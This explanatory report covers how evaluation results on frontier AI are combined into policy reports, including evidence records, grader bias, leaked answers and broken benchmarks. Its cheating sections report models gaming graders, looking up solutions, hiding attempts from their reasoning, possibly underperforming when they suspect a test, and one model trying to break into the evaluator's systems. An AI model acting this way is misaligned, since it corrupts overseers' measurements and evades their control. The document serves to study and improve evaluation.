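# Combining evaluation results into policy reports on frontier AI capabilities

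## What these reports are and what evidence they use

Policy reports on frontier AI capabilities use test results to show decision-makers what the most advanced AI systems can do. Government institutes, independent evaluators and the companies that build the systems write these reports. The practice is recent. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has run such tests only since November 2023.

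These reports usually begin when a minister or regulator wants to know what the newest AI systems can do and whether to worry about it. No single test is enough to answer that, so the writer has to combine results that differ in format, date, who or what graded them, and the conditions under which the system worked. One result may be a percentage on biology questions, another the number of hours an expert spent breaking a safeguard, and a third a company's measurement of its own product.

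On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a letter that combined evidence from three years of its own testing with data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. According to Inc. Russia, the institute acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' assessments of themselves. On 30 November Burnham read the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. 10 Downing Street's release of the same day, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced a Cabinet committee on AI and a plan to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda.

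### The kinds of report

A government trend report pools results from many systems over several years. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as a shared evidence base for government, industry and researchers, which will inform policy decisions and guide work with developers. Such reports suit slow decisions, such as where to put research money, but are poorly suited to fast ones. AISI said it aimed for regular editions, but its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, showed no second edition as of late October 2026.

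The list includes several single-model evaluations, which examine one model, or a few, around the time of release. In the newest, dated 1 December 2026, AISI found that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed "Zero Energy", a simulated attack on the network of a fictional research company. The simulation had taken five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards. Developers can use such a result to decide on safeguards and release, and security agencies can use it to judge what capabilities attackers may soon have. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, does similar work outside government.

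The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Reports up to July 2026 carry its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and it compares American systems with those of adversaries. It also has an agreement with the General Services Administration that NIST describes as supporting evaluation during federal procurement, so its results can affect what agencies buy.

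Which models get such an evaluation depends partly on politics. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Congress began asking in August why the American centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports, according to an Associated Press story published by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The published evaluations are therefore not a neutral sample of existing systems, and an author who relies on them should note which models are missing.

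A system card is the document a company issues with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The tests include frontier capability assessments, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* defines as procedures for finding out whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. Companies compare the results with capability thresholds in their own safety policies, which cover areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that recent releases had crossed new thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections. A system card therefore first records the company's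 own decision about whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Regulators and outside evaluators also read the card, but it reports a company's examination of its own product.

International syntheses collect findings from others and include few or no tests of their own. The main one is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its wording has to serve readers in many countries. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post by the AI Security Institute, credits the report's interim edition of May 2024 with helping to identify which risks were critical enough to test for.

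### The basic vocabulary

A *model* is the trained program itself. These reports mostly cover large language models, which take in text and produce text. Developers keep changing a model after its release, and each saved version is a *checkpoint*, so a model's name alone does not identify which version an evaluator tested.

An *agent* is a model that carries out a multi-step task on a user's behalf. It needs a *scaffold* (or harness), the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so the same model can score differently with a different scaffold.

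Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and produce while attempting a task. In one cyber experiment, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A model that hits the limit fails the attempt, even if it was close to finishing.

The *human baseline* is the measured or estimated performance of people on the same tasks. It helps readers interpret a raw score, but it depends on choices that the baseline figure doesn't show. The AI Security Institute lists several: how expert the people are, whether they may use the internet, how long they have, and whether they have an incentive to try hard.

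A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Evaluators infer it from the model's successes and failures on tasks of known or estimated length. On AISI's cyber tasks, the 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The model itself may take much more or less time than a human expert would.

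### The kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from auto-graded question sets. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has two private sets, in biology and chemistry, each with over 280 open-ended questions. A second language model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI plots model scores relative to this expert baseline, with models at −0.4 in biology in 2022 and +0.6 in 2025. These values are proportions of the expert score, not percentage points, since 40 points below 38% would be less than zero. A value of +0.6 therefore means an absolute score of about 61% (1.6 × 38%). The report's summary states that models exceed the experts "by up to 60%", which is correct but easy to misread as percentage points.

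Many trend lines are based on question sets because evaluators can run these sets on every new model. But answering exam questions differs from how people use AI, and the institute warned in 2024 against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

Long written tasks are slightly closer to real use. AISI asks a model for a complete laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and language-model graders score it from 1 to 10. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component and would fail. AISI had a selection of the protocols tested in a real laboratory to check whether the scores were meaningful. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

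In an agentic task, the model has to act. One AISI test uses a cyber range, a network of computers that imitates a target, with nine hidden text snippets ("flags") along the route of an attack. Grading is simple because the agent either finds a flag or does not. In the 2025 results, models increasingly found the easiest of the first three flags but rarely found the other two. AISI scored each flag in isolation, so these results do not show how likely a model was to complete the whole attack, as happened in Zero Energy a year later.

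In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. AISI's team tried to break the safeguards of two systems, released six months apart, and get answers to requests about biological misuse. Breaking the first took 10 minutes with a publicly known trick. The second took over 7 hours and required a newly invented attack. The report's figure of a 40-fold increase in effort comes from these two systems alone. The result shows that the models could be made to answer, but not whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have obtained them.

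Uplift studies compare what people achieve with an AI system and without one. In AISI's study, non-experts tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate in the AI group would be about 54%, with a range from 41% to 66%.

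Uplift studies come closest to measuring what a minister wants to know, but they are slow and expensive. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described a way to save time and money by using a few human studies to learn what level of capability is worrying, then tracking that level with cheap automated tests. It was piloting the same idea in three tiers. The automated tests take a few days. If they turn up something concerning or surprising, the institute spends a week or two on manual testing and then, if needed, several weeks on full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. A dangerous model that looks ordinary on the automated tests never reaches the later tiers, and the institute listed such false negatives as an open question.

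### The design and limits of the Frontier AI Trends Report

The Trends Report uses all five kinds of evidence. After researching more than 30 systems, the AI Security Institute wrote it to give governments, industry and the public a common understanding of current AI capabilities. It covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The report is expressly not meant to forecast or to compare particular models or developers.

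Unless a caption gives another number, each model attempted each task 10 times. AISI calculated a success rate for each task and averaged the rates across tasks. Many of the charts show the best result so far as a step line, which can only rise or stay flat, so a new model that does worse than earlier ones doesn't change it. AISI doesn't name the models, and it omits the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Both choices are defensible, but they mean that outsiders cannot compare a result on a chart with the system card of the model that produced it.

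In the appendix, AISI acknowledges that success on controlled tasks may not carry over to the real world because of cost, delay and the difficulty of fitting a system into existing work. The results describe models at the time of testing, and models can change after release. AISI may also underestimate what models can do at their best, because it often had no access to fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), did not give models as much computing power as they could use, and did not always build a scaffold to suit the model.

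The charts date each model by its first release, but AISI tested a later checkpoint of some models from before 2025. If those checkpoints were better than the original releases, the early scores are too high and progress since then looks slower than it was. Other biases affect the results in different ways, and they may not cancel out. Weak scaffolds make a model look less capable than it is, while tidy test conditions can make it look more useful to an attacker than it would be in practice.

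### From test result to published sentence

According to the summary, AI models can now complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. These figures are built from single attempts, each scored as a success or a failure. Ten attempts at a task give a success rate, the average of these rates across the apprentice-level tasks gives a model's score, and the best score to date is the point plotted on the line. The glossary defines "apprentice" as someone with one to three years of professional experience, but the list of milestones at the front gives less than one year. The discrepancy is small, but a minister who reads only the front page would think the tasks require less experience than the glossary specifies.

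An author who wants such a sentence to hold up has to work through roughly these steps:

1. Fix the question, and record for every result the checkpoint, scaffold, token budget, grader and date.
2. Read what the model did, and throw out or repair results that come from cheating, faulty tasks or bad grading.
3. Judge how far the score falls short of what the model could do with better tools, more tokens or further training.
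4. Calculate the uncertainty that remains after a limited number of tasks and attempts.
5. Compare models only after allowing for differences in the conditions of testing.
6. Where the question calls for it, combine scores into an index, convert them into human task time, or estimate a rate of progress.
7. Weigh the result against evidence of other kinds about the same risk, such as red-teaming or an uplift study.
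8. Write the sentence, with its conditions and its doubt attached, and correct it when a later result overturns it.

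## Setting the question and recording how each result was produced

A minister who asks "Is this model dangerous in cyber?" is asking several questions at once. The model might help a novice carry out an attack that was once beyond them, help a skilled gang work faster, or attack a network without human direction. An uplift study provides evidence about help to novices, and a cyber range provides evidence about what the model can do alone, so one can't replace the other. Before looking at any scores, the report's author has to rewrite the question as claims that a test could support or contradict.

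### The claim statement

A testable claim names an ability, an actor, the conditions and a date. AISI's Zero Energy result supports a claim like "By 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, running without its usual safeguards, had completed a simulated attack on a company network that had no human defenders." The shorter claim "AI can now hack companies" implies that anyone with an account could do this, although ordinary users get the model with its safeguards on. It also extends the result from one simulated network to all real company networks, including those with security staff.

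A claim that a model "can" do a task should also state whether it concerns typical performance, the best of several attempts or the worst. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) warns that an agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time may still fail on any given attempt. If attempts are independent, such an agent has only a 17% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.7 to the fifth power), which should worry a company that wants to rely on it. An attacker, however, may need only one success, and on the same assumption a model that succeeds in only 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten.

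Before the test, the evaluator should write down the claim and the result that would count against it. Otherwise, an evaluator who sees one success in ten attempts can decide afterwards to report that the model "can sometimes" do the task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, treats such *preregistration* as best practice. Under this practice, a team approves its experiments and a draft of its report before starting on the model. Public preregistration seems to be rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of 635 benchmarks and found no link to a preregistration for any of them.

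### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the match between what a test measures and the ability that the claim names. Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on a model's accuracy at answering maths problems. It is easy to make the same mistake in cybersecurity evaluations. A high score on multiple-choice questions about security supports a claim about the model's knowledge but doesn't establish whether it can break into systems.

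To find a mismatch, the author can ask whether a model could score well without the ability, perhaps because it had seen the answers in training, or have the ability and still score badly. It might refuse to answer, or the task might require another skill, such as reading very long log files. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to measure such component skills separately where they can. It also asks them to note whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts some outcome of interest. A benchmark that is only related needs support from subject experts or from a threat model, which is an account of how an attacker would cause the harm. Automated grading also draws evaluators towards abilities that a machine can score.

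A test can measure the right ability but lack *external validity*, meaning that its results provide little information about the world outside the laboratory. The missing defenders in Zero Energy are an example. Similarly, accuracy on a benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) can differ from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent (generalized accuracy).

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil-rights group, tried out draft federal testing guidance on language models that recommend houses to buyers, looking for racial bias and steering. NFHA reported in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the highest-stakes decisions were about what to measure, since even a well-run evaluation can miss the harms that matter most.

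### The evidence record

Once the claim is fixed, the author needs to check whether each available score was produced under conditions that fit the claim. The evidence record, a set of entries kept for every score, makes this check possible. Most of the fields look like bookkeeping, but a missing one can prevent the check.

| Field | What to enter | Error that a blank can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Exact version and date of the test | The author credits one version with another's score, or puts progress in the wrong year |
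| Access type | Public service, special access or downloaded weights; which company ran the model | A fault in the service looks like a limit of the model |
| Safeguards | On, off or bypassed, and by what method | A refusal looks like inability, or a laboratory-only ability looks like one that the public has |
| Scaffold | Name, version and any changes | The author credits the model with a gain that came from the software around it |
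| Tools | Internet, code execution, specialist programs | A model that looked up an answer seems to have worked it out |
| Token budget | Limits on tokens, time and money; reasoning effort | An attempt that ran out of tokens counts as proof that the model cannot do the task |
| Attempts | Number per task and the rule for combining them | The best of ten attempts passes for typical performance |
| Grader | Person, program or model; version and rubric | A stricter grader looks like a weaker model |
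| Task version | Version, subset, testing software and scoring rule | A trend line mixes easier tasks with harder ones |
| Exclusions | Tasks or attempts left out, and why | Dropped failures raise the average without anyone noticing |
| Who ran it | Developer, government or independent group | A company's test of its own product passes for an outside check |
| Who paid | Funder, and any right to approve publication | A conflict of interest stays hidden |

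How evaluators access a model matters because providers may serve the same model in a compressed form or with different limits on how much text it can take in. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the model's capabilities can then differ materially. Repeated attempts also matter because a model's answers can vary with how the provider groups incoming requests, even when the evaluator sets the model's randomness to zero.

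When scaffolds differ, the author cannot even guess the direction of the resulting error. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) compared two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code substantially raised accuracy for one version of Claude Opus and lowered it for another.

A model used as a grader can also be withdrawn. NFHA, which used one language model to grade the others, identified this as a significant operational risk because the evaluation would then stop working. An author who has only the withdrawn grader's name cannot repeat the grading, so the record should also point to the grader's prompts and outputs. The Network recommends keeping full logs of both the model's work and the grader's, together with the version of the evaluation code. It also recommends labelling every run as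 debugging, development or final, so that trial scores don't end up in a report.

A benchmark's name also doesn't always show which problems were used. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. They use their system to trace the figure to one part of one version, MATH-500, as published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Another score labeled "MATH" might come from different problems.

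Few authors will be able to fill in every field for results that other people produced. "Unknown" is the honest entry for a missing field, because later readers could mistake a guessed default for a fact. The Network does not say which items an evaluator with little money should prioritize. For policy reports, the safeguards, scaffold and token budget are probably the most important to establish first, because a mistake about any of them can make a model seem to lack a capability that it had no chance to show.

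### What NIST asks evaluators to do

Much of this appears in American guidance that is voluntary and still a draft. On 30 January 2026 CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, released NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems at developers, deployers or third parties. It covers benchmarks of language models and agents, but only those that a machine can run and grade. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) counts nine practices, which fall into three groups.

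Evaluators should write down how they will use the measurements and which capability they want to measure. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that they should also document what each benchmark measures and whether it is a direct measure or a proxy. This is the draft's version of construct validity.

To run the evaluation, the evaluator designs a protocol, tracks the results and looks for bugs. The protocol should allow comparison between models, resemble real use, limit costs and give the model a fair chance to perform well. For agents, the settings include the scaffold, the budget of tokens, time or money, and the conditions for stopping an open-ended task. CAISI singles out internet access as especially important because a model with a browser may find the answers online.

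Evaluators should quantify uncertainty, share evaluation details and make qualified claims that don't go beyond what the benchmark measures. CAISI suggests they consider reporting results for individual test items as well as averages. It lists releasing transcripts (full logs of what a model did) as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers object that CAISI treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They base this on a study of 14 models, with five runs per task, in which accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 but reliability improved only marginally. They call their findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks. But their objection holds for policy reports even if the measured trend turns out to be wrong, because two agents with the same average score can fail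 in different ways. One may fail on the same few tasks every time, which a deployer can plan around, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. A reader could not tell them apart from an evidence record that gives only a single averaged score.

NIST's AI 800-2 draft may still change. The International Network's July 2026 guide, which builds on it, linked to the January draft rather than a final version. That guide leaves agentic evaluations, red-teaming and uplift studies to other documents, so the NIST draft will be more useful to an author with cyber-range results. In August NIST opened comments on a broader draft, AI 200-2. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building assessments of any type of AI system around an organisation's own objectives.

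### Every Eval Ever: a shared format for records

NIST's guidance lists what evaluators should document, but it does not put thousands of existing results into one format. *Every Eval Ever* tries to do this with a common schema (a fixed list of fields and permitted entries) and a public database that anyone can add to. Each record covers one run of one model. It has blocks for the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the settings used to generate answers, and the scores with their meaning. The meaning must be recorded because a score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test.

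The fifth block is optional and holds task-level data. An *aggregate record* gives a summary result, such as 62% correct. A *task-level record*, which Batzner and colleagues call instance-level, gives the prompt, answer and score for a single task. For an agent, it can also include every use of a tool.

Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public test suite, and compared the answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the two runs had no tasks in common because the order of the data had changed, so the same selection procedure picked different examples. On another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. A reader who saw only the aggregate score would have taken the zero as a measure of Pythia's ability.

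The schema accepts incomplete records, a sensible compromise because a strict standard would exclude most published results. It also keeps conflicting results side by side and handles errors through explicit corrections. As a result, duplicates can remain in the database, and an author who uses it has to check that two entries do not report the same test.

By 4 May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 aggregate results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats. It best supports text-based tests of single models and only partly supports tests in which several agents interact. Much of the information the evidence record calls for was missing. The platform that ran the model was unreported in 98% of rows, largely because of one source, the preprint site alphaXiv, which supplied 71% of the runs. When Batzner and colleagues gave all 31 formats equal weight, an average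 of 27% of rows included the platform, and 23% included the token limit. The average was also 23% for temperature, a setting that controls randomness.

Reuel and colleagues audited records in the same format, so their findings are not independent confirmation, but they examined other fields in them. Of roughly 50,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For agentic benchmarks, the evaluation's plan and limits were always missing. Where developers and third parties had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for third parties. Some of these details may be in appendices that the software did not read, so the percentages reflect what a reader can easily find and may overstate how much evaluators failed to record.

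Cross-checks are also scarce, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Among the pairs with scores from more than one party, 7.2% had scores more than 5% apart. In a narrower group of 181 results that different organisations had reported, 94, or about half, differed by that much. The rate of disagreement evidently depends on how the results are grouped, and the 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. Neither rate justifies assuming that another evaluator would get the same score as the published one.

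### One model, one benchmark, two scores

An old case shows how the record works. LLaMA 65B is a language model that Meta released in 2023, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores for this model on this test, 63.7 and 48.8. Entered in the record, they look like this:

| Field | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA 65B | LLaMA 65B |
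| Benchmark | MMLU | MMLU |
| Score | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Testing software | One evaluation harness | A different evaluation harness |
| Prompt and scoring rule | To be found in the first harness | To be found in the second harness |
| Provider, attempts, exclusions | Unknown until checked | Unknown until checked |

A league table would normally show only the first three rows, and from those the results appear to contradict each other. Chance cannot explain the 14.9-point gap, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and the chance error is well under one point. The cause is in the fourth row, which lists the *evaluation harness*, the program that puts the questions to a model and scores the answers. This harness is separate from an agent's scaffold.

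The author should check the fifth row next. Harnesses can differ in how they word the same question and in how they decide which answer the model has chosen. One harness might read the letter that the model writes, while another might compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D, or to the full text of each answer. A model that knows the right answer but handles the format badly will do worse under some of these rules than under others. With task-level records, the author could find the questions on which the two results disagree and see which rule made the difference.

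Both scores are valid, and *Every Eval Ever* keeps both. Averaging them would give 56.25, which neither test produced. Plotting them as a trend, with 63.7 first and 48.8 second, would suggest that the model got worse when it had not changed. To compare the model with others, the author should use the score from the harness that tested those models, or ask for a new run if neither score came from that harness.

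## Checking results for cheating, faulty tasks and grading errors

A fully documented score can still be wrong, for example because an agent looked up the answer or a test rejected correct work. Before using any score, the author should read a sample of transcripts, sort the failures by cause, compare the grader's judgments with people's, look for leaked answers and audit the tasks that every model fails. Reading transcripts comes first because most of the other problems leave traces in them. An author with access only to published scores can do little of this, but can ask the evaluator which checks they made.

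### Reading transcripts for cheating

In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported on a search of the centre's old transcripts for cheating. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they have built it. In *solution contamination*, the model finds information that reveals the answer, for instance by searching the internet. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

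By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking any stated rule. CAISI's *Background* to the study argues that the evaluator's intent determines whether a measurement is valid, regardless of what the model understood. AISI counts an action as cheating only if it falls outside the task's scope or the task's rules forbid it, so the two bodies would report different cheating rates even for the same transcripts.

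Hamin and Edelman found that models had solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the figures were 0.1% for contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. The rate was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where some models crashed the target server instead of exploiting a particular weakness in it, as the task required.

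Reviewing only a sample of transcripts can miss rare cheating. If 4.8% of transcripts contain successful cheating, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one case. At 0.3%, the chance is only 26%. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore recommends using language models to search all the transcripts and having people check the flagged ones. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several reviewer models each receive a rubric, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a detection when the average is 5 or more. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see the cases that the models miss.

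Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), an analysis of cyber tests, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. All the models tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. That rate includes failed attempts, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 cheated far more than the models in CAISI's logs.

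AISI says that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated the results. This is a reason to trust the scores in the Trends Report more than unreviewed scores, although reviewers cannot know how many cases, if any, they missed.

### Sorting failures by cause

A failed attempt is evidence of inability only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) comes with three example scanners, which are programs that search transcripts for a pattern. One uses a language model to label refusals as partial or complete. Another looks for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, since it might then underperform deliberately. The third searches for "command not found" errors, a sign that the agent tried to run a program that wasn't installed.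 The scanners work with Inspect Scout, an open-source framework that AISI built with Meridian Labs, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

Different causes call for different treatment:

| Cause | Sign in the transcript | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines all or part of the task | Report a refusal; measure ability without safeguards if possible |
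| Missing tool or broken environment | Error messages from the tools | Repair and rerun |
| Exhausted token budget | The work stops partway | State the limit, or rerun with a higher one |
| Faulty task or test | A sound solution fails | Repair or remove the task for every model |
| Detected cheating | A shortcut that the evaluator did not intend | Apply the stated scoring rule |
| Lack of ability | A wrong approach or a wrong result | Count a failure |

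One attempt can belong in two rows. AISI misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve. The model under test kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A table of scores would show this attempt only as a failed cyber task.

### Testing the grader against people

When a language model grades the answers, people should grade some of the same answers with the same rubric. Evaluators often summarise the comparison in one agreement statistic, which doesn't show whether the grader is erratic or consistently too strict. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, proposes a statistical model that separates the two.

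Their method treats each mark from 1 to 10 as a reading of a hidden continuous quantity, φ. Cutpoints, which the method estimates from the data, divide φ into the ten marks. With one human grader, one automatic grader and two models, A and B, the equation is:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The *grader* variable is +1 for the automatic grader and −1 for the human, and the *model* variable is +1 for A and −1 for B. The gap is therefore 2β₁ between the graders and 2β₂ between the models. A Bayesian calculation gives a range of plausible values for each gap, so one analysis shows both which model did better and how far the automatic grader's marks differ from the human's.

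Values of φ are hard to interpret, so the author should convert them back into marks. Suppose the human grader gives 40% of laboratory protocols a mark of 5 or more, and the automatic grader is more lenient by 0.5 on the φ scale. The automatic grader would then give about 52% of the same protocols a mark of 5 or more. In AISI's protocol test, where 5 is the pass mark, a bias of this size could change a claim about how often models produce a feasible protocol, but it would not change which of two models did better, as long as the grader was equally lenient with both.

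A language model used as a grader may also give higher marks to answers from its own model family, a tendency called *self-bias*. To detect it, Dubois and colleagues add a term for each combination of grader and model. This requires at least one grader from a different family. They use similar terms to test whether a grader prefers long answers or marks some questions unusually harshly. When several people grade, the method can also identify who is lenient or strict, which is useful because one expert's marks are not a perfect standard.

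In one example from Dubois and colleagues, the agreement statistic was below zero, which suggests that the graders hardly agreed on anything. Agreement rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average leniency. An evaluator who found this pattern could correct a biased grader's instructions or adjust its marks, but averaging more marks from the same grader would leave the bias in place. All the researchers' examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can find a bias, but not how biased real graders are.

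### Looking for leaked answers

Evaluators can limit an agent's internet access to keep it from finding answers during a test. CAISI's *Background* cites the testing company Scale AI, which found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline. In cyber evaluations, where some internet use is legitimate, it lets agents install software and visit approved sites.

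Leaks in training data are harder to deal with, because an evaluator cannot remove what the model has learned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for such leaks. GPT-5 received the description and official solution of each SWE-bench Verified problem, then had 15 turns to get task details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5 had itself given too much away. All three models reproduced official solutions or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

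Transcripts can also help explain surprising results. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect models' exposure to it during training, and has stopped reporting scores on it. The recall test shows that models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points this added to their scores. A report author therefore can't correct a contaminated score by subtracting points, and should look for a private or newer test of the same ability.

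### Auditing the tasks that every model fails

When every model fails a task, the task is either too hard for all of them or faulty. To check SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Often the tests required details that were missing from the problem description, so working solutions failed.

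OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, picking those most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining failures could have been caused by faulty problems. A model that scored well above 84% would probably have seen some of the answers.

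OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. Those counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, hence OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. The 445 tasks that passed the filter got no deeper review, so the total may be higher. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. That is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, because "broken" also covers tasks that are too easy to pass.

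The top score on those 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Only 531 were sound according to the agents' review, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, since the agents found them in about 4% of the benchmark, or 30 tasks. In the other cases, the model may have guessed what the tests required or known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. An audit should therefore include some tasks that models pass, because checking only failures misses the errors that raise scores.

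In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The changes affected 42% of all 350 original problems. A month earlier, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, as Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. Claims about which model was ahead therefore mostly still hold, but a trend line joining old scores to new ones would make the corrections look like progress by the models.

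### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can be common enough to leave an evaluator without a usable score. In June 2026, METR (2026) summarized its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had access to the final checkpoint, to a version without safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning. On METR's suite of software tasks, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. It exploited bugs in the test environment and obtained information about hidden tests and expected answers.

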